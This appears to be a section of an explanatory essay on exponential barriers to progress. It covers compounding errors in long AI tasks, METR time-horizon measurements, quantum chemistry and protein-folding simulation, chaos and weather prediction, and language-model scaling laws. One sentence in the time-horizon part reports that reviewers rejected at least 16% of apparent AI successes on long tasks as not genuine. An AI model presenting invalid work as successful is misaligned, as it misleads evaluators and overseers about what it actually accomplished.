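Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence about the training methods they tested, but they do not establish a limit for all reinforcement learning. A curriculum, for example, changes which problems a model can learn to solve during training. It still requires intermediate problems that the model can sometimes solve, and for some tasks nobody may know how to construct them.

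### How errors compound

A model that has learned every step of a task can still fail the whole task. If each step independently goes wrong with probability e, and any mistake makes the run fail, a run of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, half of all runs fail by about step 69, and at 99.9%, by about step 693. A task of 10,000 steps would succeed about once in 22,000 runs at 99.9% and practically never at 99%.

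In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that language models that write one token at a time are doomed. His argument assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate cannot fall far enough, and that a model never recovers from an error.

Sinha and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a tiny improvement on a short test can correspond to a large increase in the length of task a model can complete. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the single-step score, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

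Error correction can remove the exponential. Suppose a task has 690 steps, each 99% reliable, and is divided into ten blocks of 69 steps with a reliable test after each block. About half of the attempts at a block fail, but only the failed block has to be repeated. Each block therefore takes about two attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 20 block attempts. Without the tests, only about one full run in a thousand would succeed. Software tests and proof checkers such as Lean can provide such tests, but many tasks have no reliable test until the end, or none at all.

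Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out long tasks that require no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then told it at every turn which words to look up and add to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller models were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. One reason was that models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own mistakes, so errors were not independent. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models reason before answering largely fixed it.

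The simple formula can therefore be too pessimistic, because it leaves out the ability to correct mistakes, or too optimistic, because it leaves out the tendency of one mistake to cause others.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. The horizon measures difficulty, and a model usually finishes such a task several times faster than the expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

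These measurements allow a rough check of the compounding formula. If errors occurred at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a ratio between four and ten for a range of models. For the best public models in early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. With a constant error rate, 80% success at 1.5 hours would mean only 17% success at 12 hours. Success therefore falls more slowly with task length than the formula predicts.

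Differences between tasks explain part of this. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures thus reflect something the model can't do rather than bad luck over many steps. The gradual decline also makes high reliability much harder to reach. Extending METR's type of curve to 99% success shrinks a 12-hour horizon to less than a minute. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

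Horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra recalls predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon, then about five hours, would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, although the uncertainty ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold in a year.

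The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length. In METR's report on early 2026, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because they were not genuine.

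Progress is less clear where no program can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons for everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as covered by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That would put the 50% horizon at a few hours instead of a week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, extrapolations of METR's measurements give horizons 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's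 internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

Naam's comparison relies on converting general benchmark scores into horizons, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The direction of the gap is unsurprising, because METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Models can also notice and fix their mistakes more easily when they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which are both missing from much everyday research.

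## Simulating molecules and predicting chaotic systems

Physics also has exponential barriers. The memory needed to describe a molecule exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially with time. Chemists have found many ways around the memory barrier, because most molecules have structure that a program can exploit. Forecasters have fewer options, because they lack information that more computing time can't supply.

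### Why exact simulation needs 2ⁿ numbers

An electron's spin has two basic states, up and down, so n spins have 2ⁿ possible arrangements. A quantum state assigns each arrangement a complex number called an amplitude, whose squared magnitude is the probability of finding that arrangement. At 16 bytes per amplitude, storing the state of 50 spins takes about 18 petabytes, and each additional spin doubles this. If the spins were independent, two amplitudes for each would be enough, or 100 in total. But interacting spins usually become entangled, which means that describing each one separately doesn't determine the state of the whole.

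Chemists rarely need all the amplitudes. They most often calculate the ground-state energy, the lowest energy a molecule's electrons can have, because differences between such energies largely determine which reactions occur. They usually aim for an error below 1 kcal/mol, known as chemical accuracy. An error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate at room temperature by a factor of about five. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) notes that finding the ground-state energy can take exponential time in the worst case, but that it is easier in practice, partly because the ground states of physical systems can have low entanglement.

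### Approximations that exploit structure

Tensor networks store weakly entangled states compactly. The simplest type describes a chain of particles by giving each particle two D × D matrices, one for each of its two states. To get the amplitude of an arrangement, a program picks one matrix per particle and multiplies them together. With D = 1,000, a chain of 50 particles takes 100 million numbers instead of about 10¹⁵. But D has to double for every extra bit of entanglement between the two halves of the chain. In many chains with short-range interactions, this entanglement stays about the same however long the chain is. On a flat grid of n particles, though, the border between the halves is about √n particles long, so D can grow as 2^(c√n).

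Density functional theory replaces the amplitudes with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. On a grid with 100 points in each direction, the density takes a million numbers for any number of electrons, while the amplitudes for the positions of ten electrons would take 10⁶⁰. Hohenberg and Kohn proved in 1964 that the density determines the ground-state energy. The standard method takes about N³ steps for N electrons. However, one part of the formula, the exchange-correlation functional, is unknown, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations to it. Schuch and Verstraete showed in 2009 that computing the exact functional is NP-hard, so the exponential barrier reappears in this unknown part.

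Coupled-cluster methods start from a simple picture in which every electron has its own orbital. They add corrections in which one, two or three electrons move to other orbitals, and treat larger rearrangements as combinations of these small ones. According to *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?* (Lee and Dieng, 2025), the computation needed for the standard version grows as N⁷, where N is the size of the molecule, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 128. Versions that exploit the weak correlation between distant electrons need much less computation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, applied one to chain-shaped hydrocarbons and found that the computation grew roughly in proportion to the chain's length, with a constant error per carbon atom.

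Coupled-cluster methods need a starting approximation that is roughly right. They can fail when a bond stretches until it breaks, or when a molecule contains several metal atoms, because many arrangements of the electrons may then matter equally.

### The sign problem

Quantum Monte Carlo methods estimate the energy from a random sample of electron arrangements. This works well if every arrangement has a positive weight, because a program can then treat the weights as probabilities. But exchanging two electrons reverses the sign of their amplitude, so some weights are negative, and the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

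Suppose the fraction of the total that remains after the cancellation halves with every added particle. With 20 particles, it is about one in a million, and the random error has to be smaller than that. The error of an average over M samples shrinks as 1/√M, so the program needs more than 10¹² samples. With 40 particles, it needs more than 10²⁴.

*Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations* (Troyer and Wiese, 2005) proved that the sign problem is NP-hard. Troyer and Wiese took an NP-hard problem, finding the lowest energy of a spin glass, and rewrote it as a quantum simulation with a sign problem. A spin glass is a set of tiny magnets with randomly conflicting interactions.

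Unless P = NP, the theorem rules out a general remedy that works for every system, but particular systems can still be easy to simulate. *Sign Problem in Quantum Monte Carlo Simulation* (2022) points out that many models of particles on a grid have no sign problem, or one that grows only polynomially.

### Neural networks in chemistry

A neural network can represent the amplitudes by taking the positions of all the electrons as input and outputting one amplitude. The ground state has the lowest possible energy, so training can lower the energy of the state the network represents, without data from other methods. The program samples positions according to the squared amplitude, which is never negative, so it avoids the sign problem. The method assumes that a network of manageable size can represent the ground state and that training will find it.

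Other networks learn the missing part of density functional theory. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a functional trained on about 400,000 energy differences from highly accurate calculations that take a lot of computing time. On a broad set of tests, its error was 2.8 kcal/mol, which is lower than that of leading functionals that need more computation but still short of chemical accuracy. The tests covered compounds of main-group elements, which leaves out most metals used in catalysts. Skala also relies on a standard correction for the weak long-range attraction between molecules.

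Learned force fields predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms, without modeling the electrons. *UMA* (2025) presents a family of these models. One of their main sources of training data is OMol25, a set of more than 100 million density functional calculations covering over 80 elements. Those calculations took at least six billion processor hours, but a trained model can estimate a new molecule's energy very quickly. The model also inherits the errors of the calculations it was trained on.

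Lee and Dieng tested how well force fields generalise. They trained networks on stable molecules and found that more data steadily reduced the error on similar molecules, but did not help the networks predict how the energy of a hydrogen molecule changes as its two atoms move apart. Leading models trained on OMol25, a dataset that includes breaking bonds, sometimes failed on such simple molecules too. They also failed to reproduce the repulsion between two bare protons, which follows from Coulomb's law. Chemists would not normally simulate anything like two bare protons, so this failure is weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary molecules, but it does suggest that the models had fitted the energies in their data without learning the law behind them.

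### What quantum computers could add

A quantum computer avoids the memory barrier because n qubits can directly hold the state of n two-state particles. Finding the ground-state energy is harder. One approach trains an adjustable circuit, but the training can encounter barren plateaus. The main alternative, phase estimation, needs a starting state that resembles the ground state. It takes about 1/S² runs, where S is the overlap between the two states and ranges from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (a perfect match). If a molecule has 100 separate parts and the starting state has an overlap of 0.9 on each, S is 0.9¹⁰⁰ and phase estimation takes more than a billion runs.

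Lee and colleagues used this requirement to question whether quantum computers have an exponential advantage in chemistry. A good starting state would usually come from a classical method, but a method that can find one may also be able to calculate the energy. They examined clusters of iron and sulphur atoms, including the FeMo-cofactor, the part of an enzyme where bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia. For simple starting states, S² fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms, to about 10⁻⁷ for the FeMo-cofactor. They conclude that nobody has yet found evidence of an exponential advantage across chemistry. This doesn't prove that there is none, and a proof would need a precise definition of "chemistry in general", which doesn't exist.

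The FeMo-cofactor was a standard example of a molecule thought to need a quantum computer to simulate. The usual model has 152 places for electrons, so an exact description could take up to 2¹⁵², or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, numbers. Zhai, Li and colleagues estimated its ground-state energy with an uncertainty of about 1.25 kcal/mol in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026). They realised that the difficulty lay mainly in choosing among many fairly simple states. Starting from 78,750 initial guesses, they ranked the candidates with methods that needed less compute, then applied coupled-cluster and tensor-network calculations to the best.

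The final step of this estimate extrapolates from smaller calculations. No theory guarantees that the extrapolation is accurate, but two different methods gave nearly the same answer. The ranking also produced a starting state with an overlap of about 0.45 with states within 1 kcal/mol of the lowest energy. Phase estimation would need only a few runs from this state, but preparing it classically already solves most of the problem, as Lee and colleagues had argued.

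*The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of quantum and classical computing for seven difficult molecular models. It estimated that a quantum computer with roughly 4 to 18 million physical qubits would take between half an hour and nine days per model. Even at an optimistic $7,000 an hour for the quantum computer, classical computing was cheaper for six of the seven. For the seventh, the FeMo-cofactor, the cheaper option depended on the classical method and how its cost was extrapolated.

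A quantum computer could be useful without an exponential advantage. Chemists care about molecules of limited size and answers of limited accuracy, so a polynomial or even a constant-factor speedup might be enough (Chan, 2024, *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*). In July 2026, IBM scientists reported that their quantum computer had outpaced classical machines on useful computations in three experiments (Greene, 2026, *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*).

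### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find this shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids has two adjustable angles with three settings each, the chain has 3²⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 10⁹⁵. Trying them all at 10¹³ a second would take around 10⁷⁵ years. Many proteins fold in less than a second because partly folded shapes usually have lower energy than unfolded ones, which guides the chain towards the final shape. This drop in energy corresponds to a click in the lock example whenever a switch is set correctly.

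In 1998 theorists proved that protein folding is NP-hard in a simplified model. In this model, the chain lies on a grid, each amino acid either attracts or repels water, and the task is to place as many water-repelling ones as possible next to each other. This is compatible with fast folding in nature. The proof covers all possible sequences, whereas evolution favours those that fold quickly and reliably. The model also requires the best possible shape, while a real protein may settle into one that is merely stable.

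*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Ramez Naam, who included some cases of protein folding among the exponentially hard problems he cited against rapid AI progress. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international test with errors of about the width of an atom. It did this without simulating the folding process, by learning from two kinds of data:

- Known structures. Biologists had spent decades measuring the shapes of more than 100,000 proteins.
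- Related sequences. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one may be harmful unless the other changes too. Touching pairs therefore tend to change together across species, which reveals parts of the chain that are close to each other.

AlphaFold's success is consistent with the NP-hardness theorem, because AlphaFold is not guaranteed to work for arbitrary chains. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, because it has less evolutionary data to use. It usually predicts a single shape, although many proteins work by switching between several, and it does not show how a protein folds.

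### What is still hard to simulate

Some quantum systems have no known shortcut. In strongly correlated materials, many arrangements of the electrons matter at once. Lee and colleagues say that accurate calculations for real materials of this kind remain challenging, though simpler models have become much more tractable. Simulating how a system changes over time is often harder than finding its ground state. After a sudden disturbance, entanglement typically grows steadily, so a tensor network's D must grow exponentially with the length of time simulated. Quantum computers have a clearer advantage here than in finding ground states, because they can simulate these changes in polynomial time.

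Approximate methods can also fail without warning. Koh and colleagues checked published energies for models of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, and found two that were too high by about 20 and 14 kcal/mol. Their own tests showed that a tensor-network calculation can end in the wrong state and still pass strict convergence checks.

### How chaos limits prediction

Around 1890, Henri Poincaré found that three bodies attracting each other by gravity can move chaotically (Highfield, 2026, *How Science Works*). The laws of motion determine their paths exactly, but a tiny difference in starting positions can lead to a completely different outcome.

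Suppose an error starts at size δ and grows as e^(λt), where t is time and λ is the growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, the prediction horizon is

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely always extends the forecast by the same amount, (ln 10)/λ, which is about 3.3 times as long as an error takes to double. Similarly, making a computer ten times as fast adds only a fixed amount to the n that a 2ⁿ search can handle.

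Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly errors grow when a ball bounces without friction between three round posts, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart. A ball that arrives slightly off its expected path hits a part of the post that faces a slightly different direction. If the ball is off by δ centimetres, that direction differs by at least δ/2 radians, and the ball's path after the bounce differs by twice as much, or at least δ radians. Over the 5 cm to the next post, the error grows to at least 5δ centimetres, so each bounce multiplies it by at least five.

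| Error at launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.01 mm | 4.7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m, the size of an atom | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 21.9 |

Heninger concludes that even a superintelligence could not predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. That limit is too strict for an 80-gram ball. The uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, although vibrations and surface roughness would make this hopeless in practice. But the exact limit barely affects the argument, since ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces.

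### How far ahead the weather is predictable

In 1966 Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which suggested that detailed forecasts would become useless after about two weeks. Edward Lorenz gave a stronger argument for a limit in 1969. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems. Suppose errors take four days to spread to the largest features from those half the size, and each earlier step, between smaller features, takes half as long as the step after it. The total never exceeds eight days, however small the original error. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect. This limit is fixed, whereas the pinball horizon keeps growing slowly as precision improves.

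Machine-learning models have overcome one supposed barrier in weather forecasting. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would require about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search for past days closely resembling the present one, a method that suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Neural networks trained on about 40 years of data now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. They learn a general rule for how the weather changes and can apply what they learn in one region to another.

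Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, using one of these networks, Google DeepMind's GraphCast. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they used gradient descent to adjust the estimated state of the atmosphere so that GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. In 61 of these cases, which they optimised over 32 days, the forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for practical skill for 27.5 days, and some skill remained until day 33.

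The adjustment used the later weather, so these are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. The experiment shows that good starting states exist for GraphCast, but not that anyone could identify them in time. GraphCast is itself chaotic, and errors in it double about once a day after the first few days. Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers for windows longer than 14 days because these required ever finer adjustments to the starting state.

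The adjustments may also partly compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim used the adjusted starting states in a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They accept that the adjustments mix real corrections with fixes specific to GraphCast. As support for the view that some corrections are real, they note that the average adjustment strengthens the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests their weather data underestimate.

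A deeper problem, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, is that such networks lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast changes. In a simplified chaotic system, errors grew about eight times more slowly in a network given only the large-scale variables than in the true system. Similarly, a version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, while one that advances an hour at a time had error growth resembling the butterfly effect and was skilful for only 2.0 days. Slow error growth in a network is therefore poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere.

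Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not another run of the same model, so small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz's argument implies. Their result is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is a hard limit for large-scale weather. It doesn't establish a 30-day limit, because fitting a model's path to known weather is much easier than finding that path in advance.

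### Controlling instead of predicting

Someone who can keep intervening doesn't need a long prediction horizon. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture on weather that John von Neumann gave around 1950: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." With feedback, a controller measures the system, corrects it and measures again, so errors grow only during the delay τ between a measurement and the correction. If each measurement has an error of δ, the controller can keep the error below Δ only if

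τ < (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The right-hand side is still the prediction horizon, but it now has to cover only a single delay instead of the whole task. A person takes a fifth of a second to react. In that time, a small tilt roughly doubles for a one-metre broomstick balanced on a hand and grows about sevenfold for a 15 cm pencil. The pencil is therefore much harder for a person to balance, though not for a machine with faster reactions.

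Chaos can reduce the effort needed to control a system, because small pushes eventually have large effects. In 1990 Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed how to hold a chaotic system near a regular cycle. The system repeatedly passes close to such cycles but normally moves away, so a controller can wait until it approaches one and then keep it there with tiny corrections.

People can also avoid the chaotic part of a system. Heninger notes that expert pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that lead back to the flippers, so it spends little time among the posts. Engineers can redesign the surroundings, for example by putting markers on a warehouse floor so that robots can always determine their position.

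All of this requires fast and precise enough measurements, and strong enough pushes that act on every direction in which errors grow. The weather has far too many such directions for anyone to measure them all. A small push today might redirect a storm in three weeks, but choosing the right push would require a three-week forecast. Once the storm is predictable, a small push has little time to grow, and a mature hurricane releases heat at more than a hundred times the rate at which the world generates electricity.

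## Scaling laws: how much each gain costs

Most of the barriers so far are theorems or conjectures about hard cases. For language models, researchers can also measure how the error falls as they add parameters, data and computing power. They call a formula fitted to such measurements a scaling law. These formulas are usually power laws, under which adding resources always reduces the error, but each further reduction can require a very large increase in resources.

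### The standard formula

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its error is called the loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute it, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 25% after the first three words, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At 50%, the loss would be about 0.69. The model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens of a text it has not trained on.

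In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published what is now the standard formula, often named after their model Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is a floor that comes from the text itself. Many words can follow "I really like", so even a perfect predictor would have some loss.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on only D tokens.

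Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to many training runs of different sizes. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' fit for language gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Halving the second term therefore takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much data. Training takes roughly 6ND operations (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026), so halving both terms takes about 91 times as much compute. Increasing only N or only D soon stops helping, because the other term stays the same.

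### What a small exponent costs

An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), found that the same gain takes much more compute. It trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with the best choice of model size, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much.

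This is still not an exponential barrier in the usual sense. Under a power law, each halving of the loss multiplies the required resources by the same factor, so the second halving takes another factor of a million. If the loss instead fell in proportion to 1/log C, each halving would require squaring the compute, and the factor would keep growing. But the distinction helps little when the exponent is small, since two halvings at an exponent of 0.05 already take 10¹² times the compute.

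Much of the difference between a million and 91 comes from the floor, E, which Kaplan and colleagues' formula leaves out. Without a floor, any flattening of the curve lowers the fitted exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted both kinds of formula to points read off OpenAI's published curve for GPT-4. The compute exponent was 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one, and the formula with a floor fitted far better. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that leaving out the floor can make exponents appear less than half their true size.

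Exponents vary between kinds of data too. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted the standard formula to 22 combinations of model size and data for a model of biological cells, and got

L(N, D) = 2.90 + 20,500/N^0.81 + 4,280/D^0.57

The table compares the compute needed for a halving under each fit.

| Fit | What halves | Compute exponent | Compute needed |
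|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, 2020 | the whole loss | 0.050 | 1,000,000 times |
| GPT-4 curve, no floor | the whole loss | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
| GPT-4 curve, with floor | the loss above the floor | 0.120 | 320 times |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | the loss above the floor | 0.154 | 91 times |
| Single cells, 2026 | the loss above the floor | 0.335 | 8 times |

The lower prices buy less, because halving the part above the floor may barely change the total.

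Researchers disagree about how far such fits can be extrapolated. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce, though the paper's own experiments suggest that careful tuning gives usable laws even at a few million parameters. The floor is especially hard to determine. In *Predict before you train*, a particle physics paper, floor values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted the data almost equally well. Barkeshli and colleagues add that the standard formula lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than separate curves for parameters and data.

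### Does the exponent come from the data's dimension?

In 2020 Sharma and Kaplan proposed that the exponent reflects the data's intrinsic dimension d. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A network with N parameters can divide the data's d-dimensional surface into about N regions, each about N^(−1/d) wide.
2. Within each region the network fits a flat piece to a smooth function, which leaves an error proportional to the width squared.
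3. The loss grows as the square of this error, so it is proportional to the width to the fourth power, or N^(−4/d).

If d is 40, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many parameters. The curse of dimensionality thus appears here as a small exponent. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the number of examples, D, with the distance between neighbouring examples replacing the width. They also described a second regime, in which the loss above the floor falls as 1/D whatever the dimension.

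The account works well where researchers can control the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed it with networks trained to imitate other networks. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) cites particle-collision research that links the exponent to the number of particles, which determines how many variables describe a collision.

The evidence is weaker for language. The 2020 exponent for parameters, 0.076, implies a dimension of about 53, while Chinchilla's 0.34 implies about 12, although both studies used ordinary text. Tokens may not lie near a smooth surface. Cagnetta and colleagues also predicted data exponents for text from the correlations between tokens, without using a dimension.

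Power laws also appear in a task that seems to have no such surface. Barkeshli and colleagues linked about 8,000 points at random and trained small transformers to predict the next step of a random walk along the links. The model only has to learn a table of probabilities, and the data contain no power laws, but the loss still followed one, with an exponent of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. When the team trained models on progressively simpler imitations of English, the exponent for parameters changed steadily while the one for data stayed near 0.5. Dimension is probably one of several influences on the exponent.

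If the data determine the exponent, engineers may be able to change it. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws* reports that training an otherwise identical network on a different data distribution can change the exponent.

### Linear gains from exponential inputs

Some measures of performance improve even more slowly than a power law. In 2024 Udandarao and colleagues studied 34 models trained on captioned images, using five standard datasets. They counted how often each of thousands of concepts occurred in the training data, then tested the models on those concepts without further training. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the count, so a linear gain required exponentially more data.

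Suppose accuracy on a concept rises by ten percentage points each time the number of examples of it grows tenfold. Raising accuracy on a rare bird from 30% to 60% then takes a thousand times as many pictures of it. Getting them by simply collecting more of the web would mean making the whole dataset a thousand times as large, and most of the new pictures would show common things. This is a serious obstacle for rare concepts, but much of it comes from collecting at random, and someone who cares about the bird can search for pictures of it instead.

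The computer scientist Edward Felten described a similar pattern in chess in a 2018 post on the Princeton CITP blog. Over more than 30 years, the Elo ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. Felten thought designing better machines might well have the same diminishing returns.

However, the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%, and every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. If a program gains 400 points per decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent rise tenfold each decade. The returns to computing can therefore look linear or exponential, depending on whether one plots the rating or the odds.

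### Why loss and ratings say little about usefulness

Neither scale measures how much an improvement is worth. A gain of 100 points might take a chess program from slightly worse than the world champion to slightly better, or it might improve a program that was already unbeatable.

Loss is an average that weights every token equally. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens and depends on one of them. If a better model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 99%, the average loss falls by only 0.005. Small differences in loss can also determine whether a model completes a long task, because errors compound over many steps.

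A model's abilities can change greatly over a narrow range of loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's base models (models after pretraining only) and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. On a set of OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76, only about 23% below GPT-3.5, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

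A base model's loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that this loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the finished models improved enormously. Jared Kaplan, a lead author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same problem in a reply to OpenAI (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports his argument that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in ability but almost no change in loss.

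Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this for models that anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading commercial models.

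### Ways to lower the price

A scaling law describes what happens when engineers add resources without changing the method. They can often get more by changing it.

Choosing the training examples can make the error fall exponentially instead of as a power law. Suppose a learner has to find a hidden cutoff between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether some number is above the cutoff. A thousand random examples narrow the cutoff to a range about 0.002 wide, and most of them add nothing because they lie far from the cutoff. If the learner always picks the middle of the remaining range, ten examples narrow it to about 0.001.

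Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that discarding uninformative examples can beat power-law scaling in a simple model of learning, given a good enough way to rank the examples. They also beat it in experiments with image classifiers. It was better to keep the hard examples when they had plenty of data and the easy ones when they had little. Ranking examples well is difficult in realistic datasets, and someone has to collect the larger dataset first.

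Better data seem to have mattered more than better training methods in small public models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and the newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44, nearly halving it every year.

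These factors probably don't apply to the largest models. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. Strict filtering can even harm a large model, because it leaves so little text that training has to repeat it many times. The factor of 3.7 also understates the value of better methods, because their main benefit was to make very large training runs possible.

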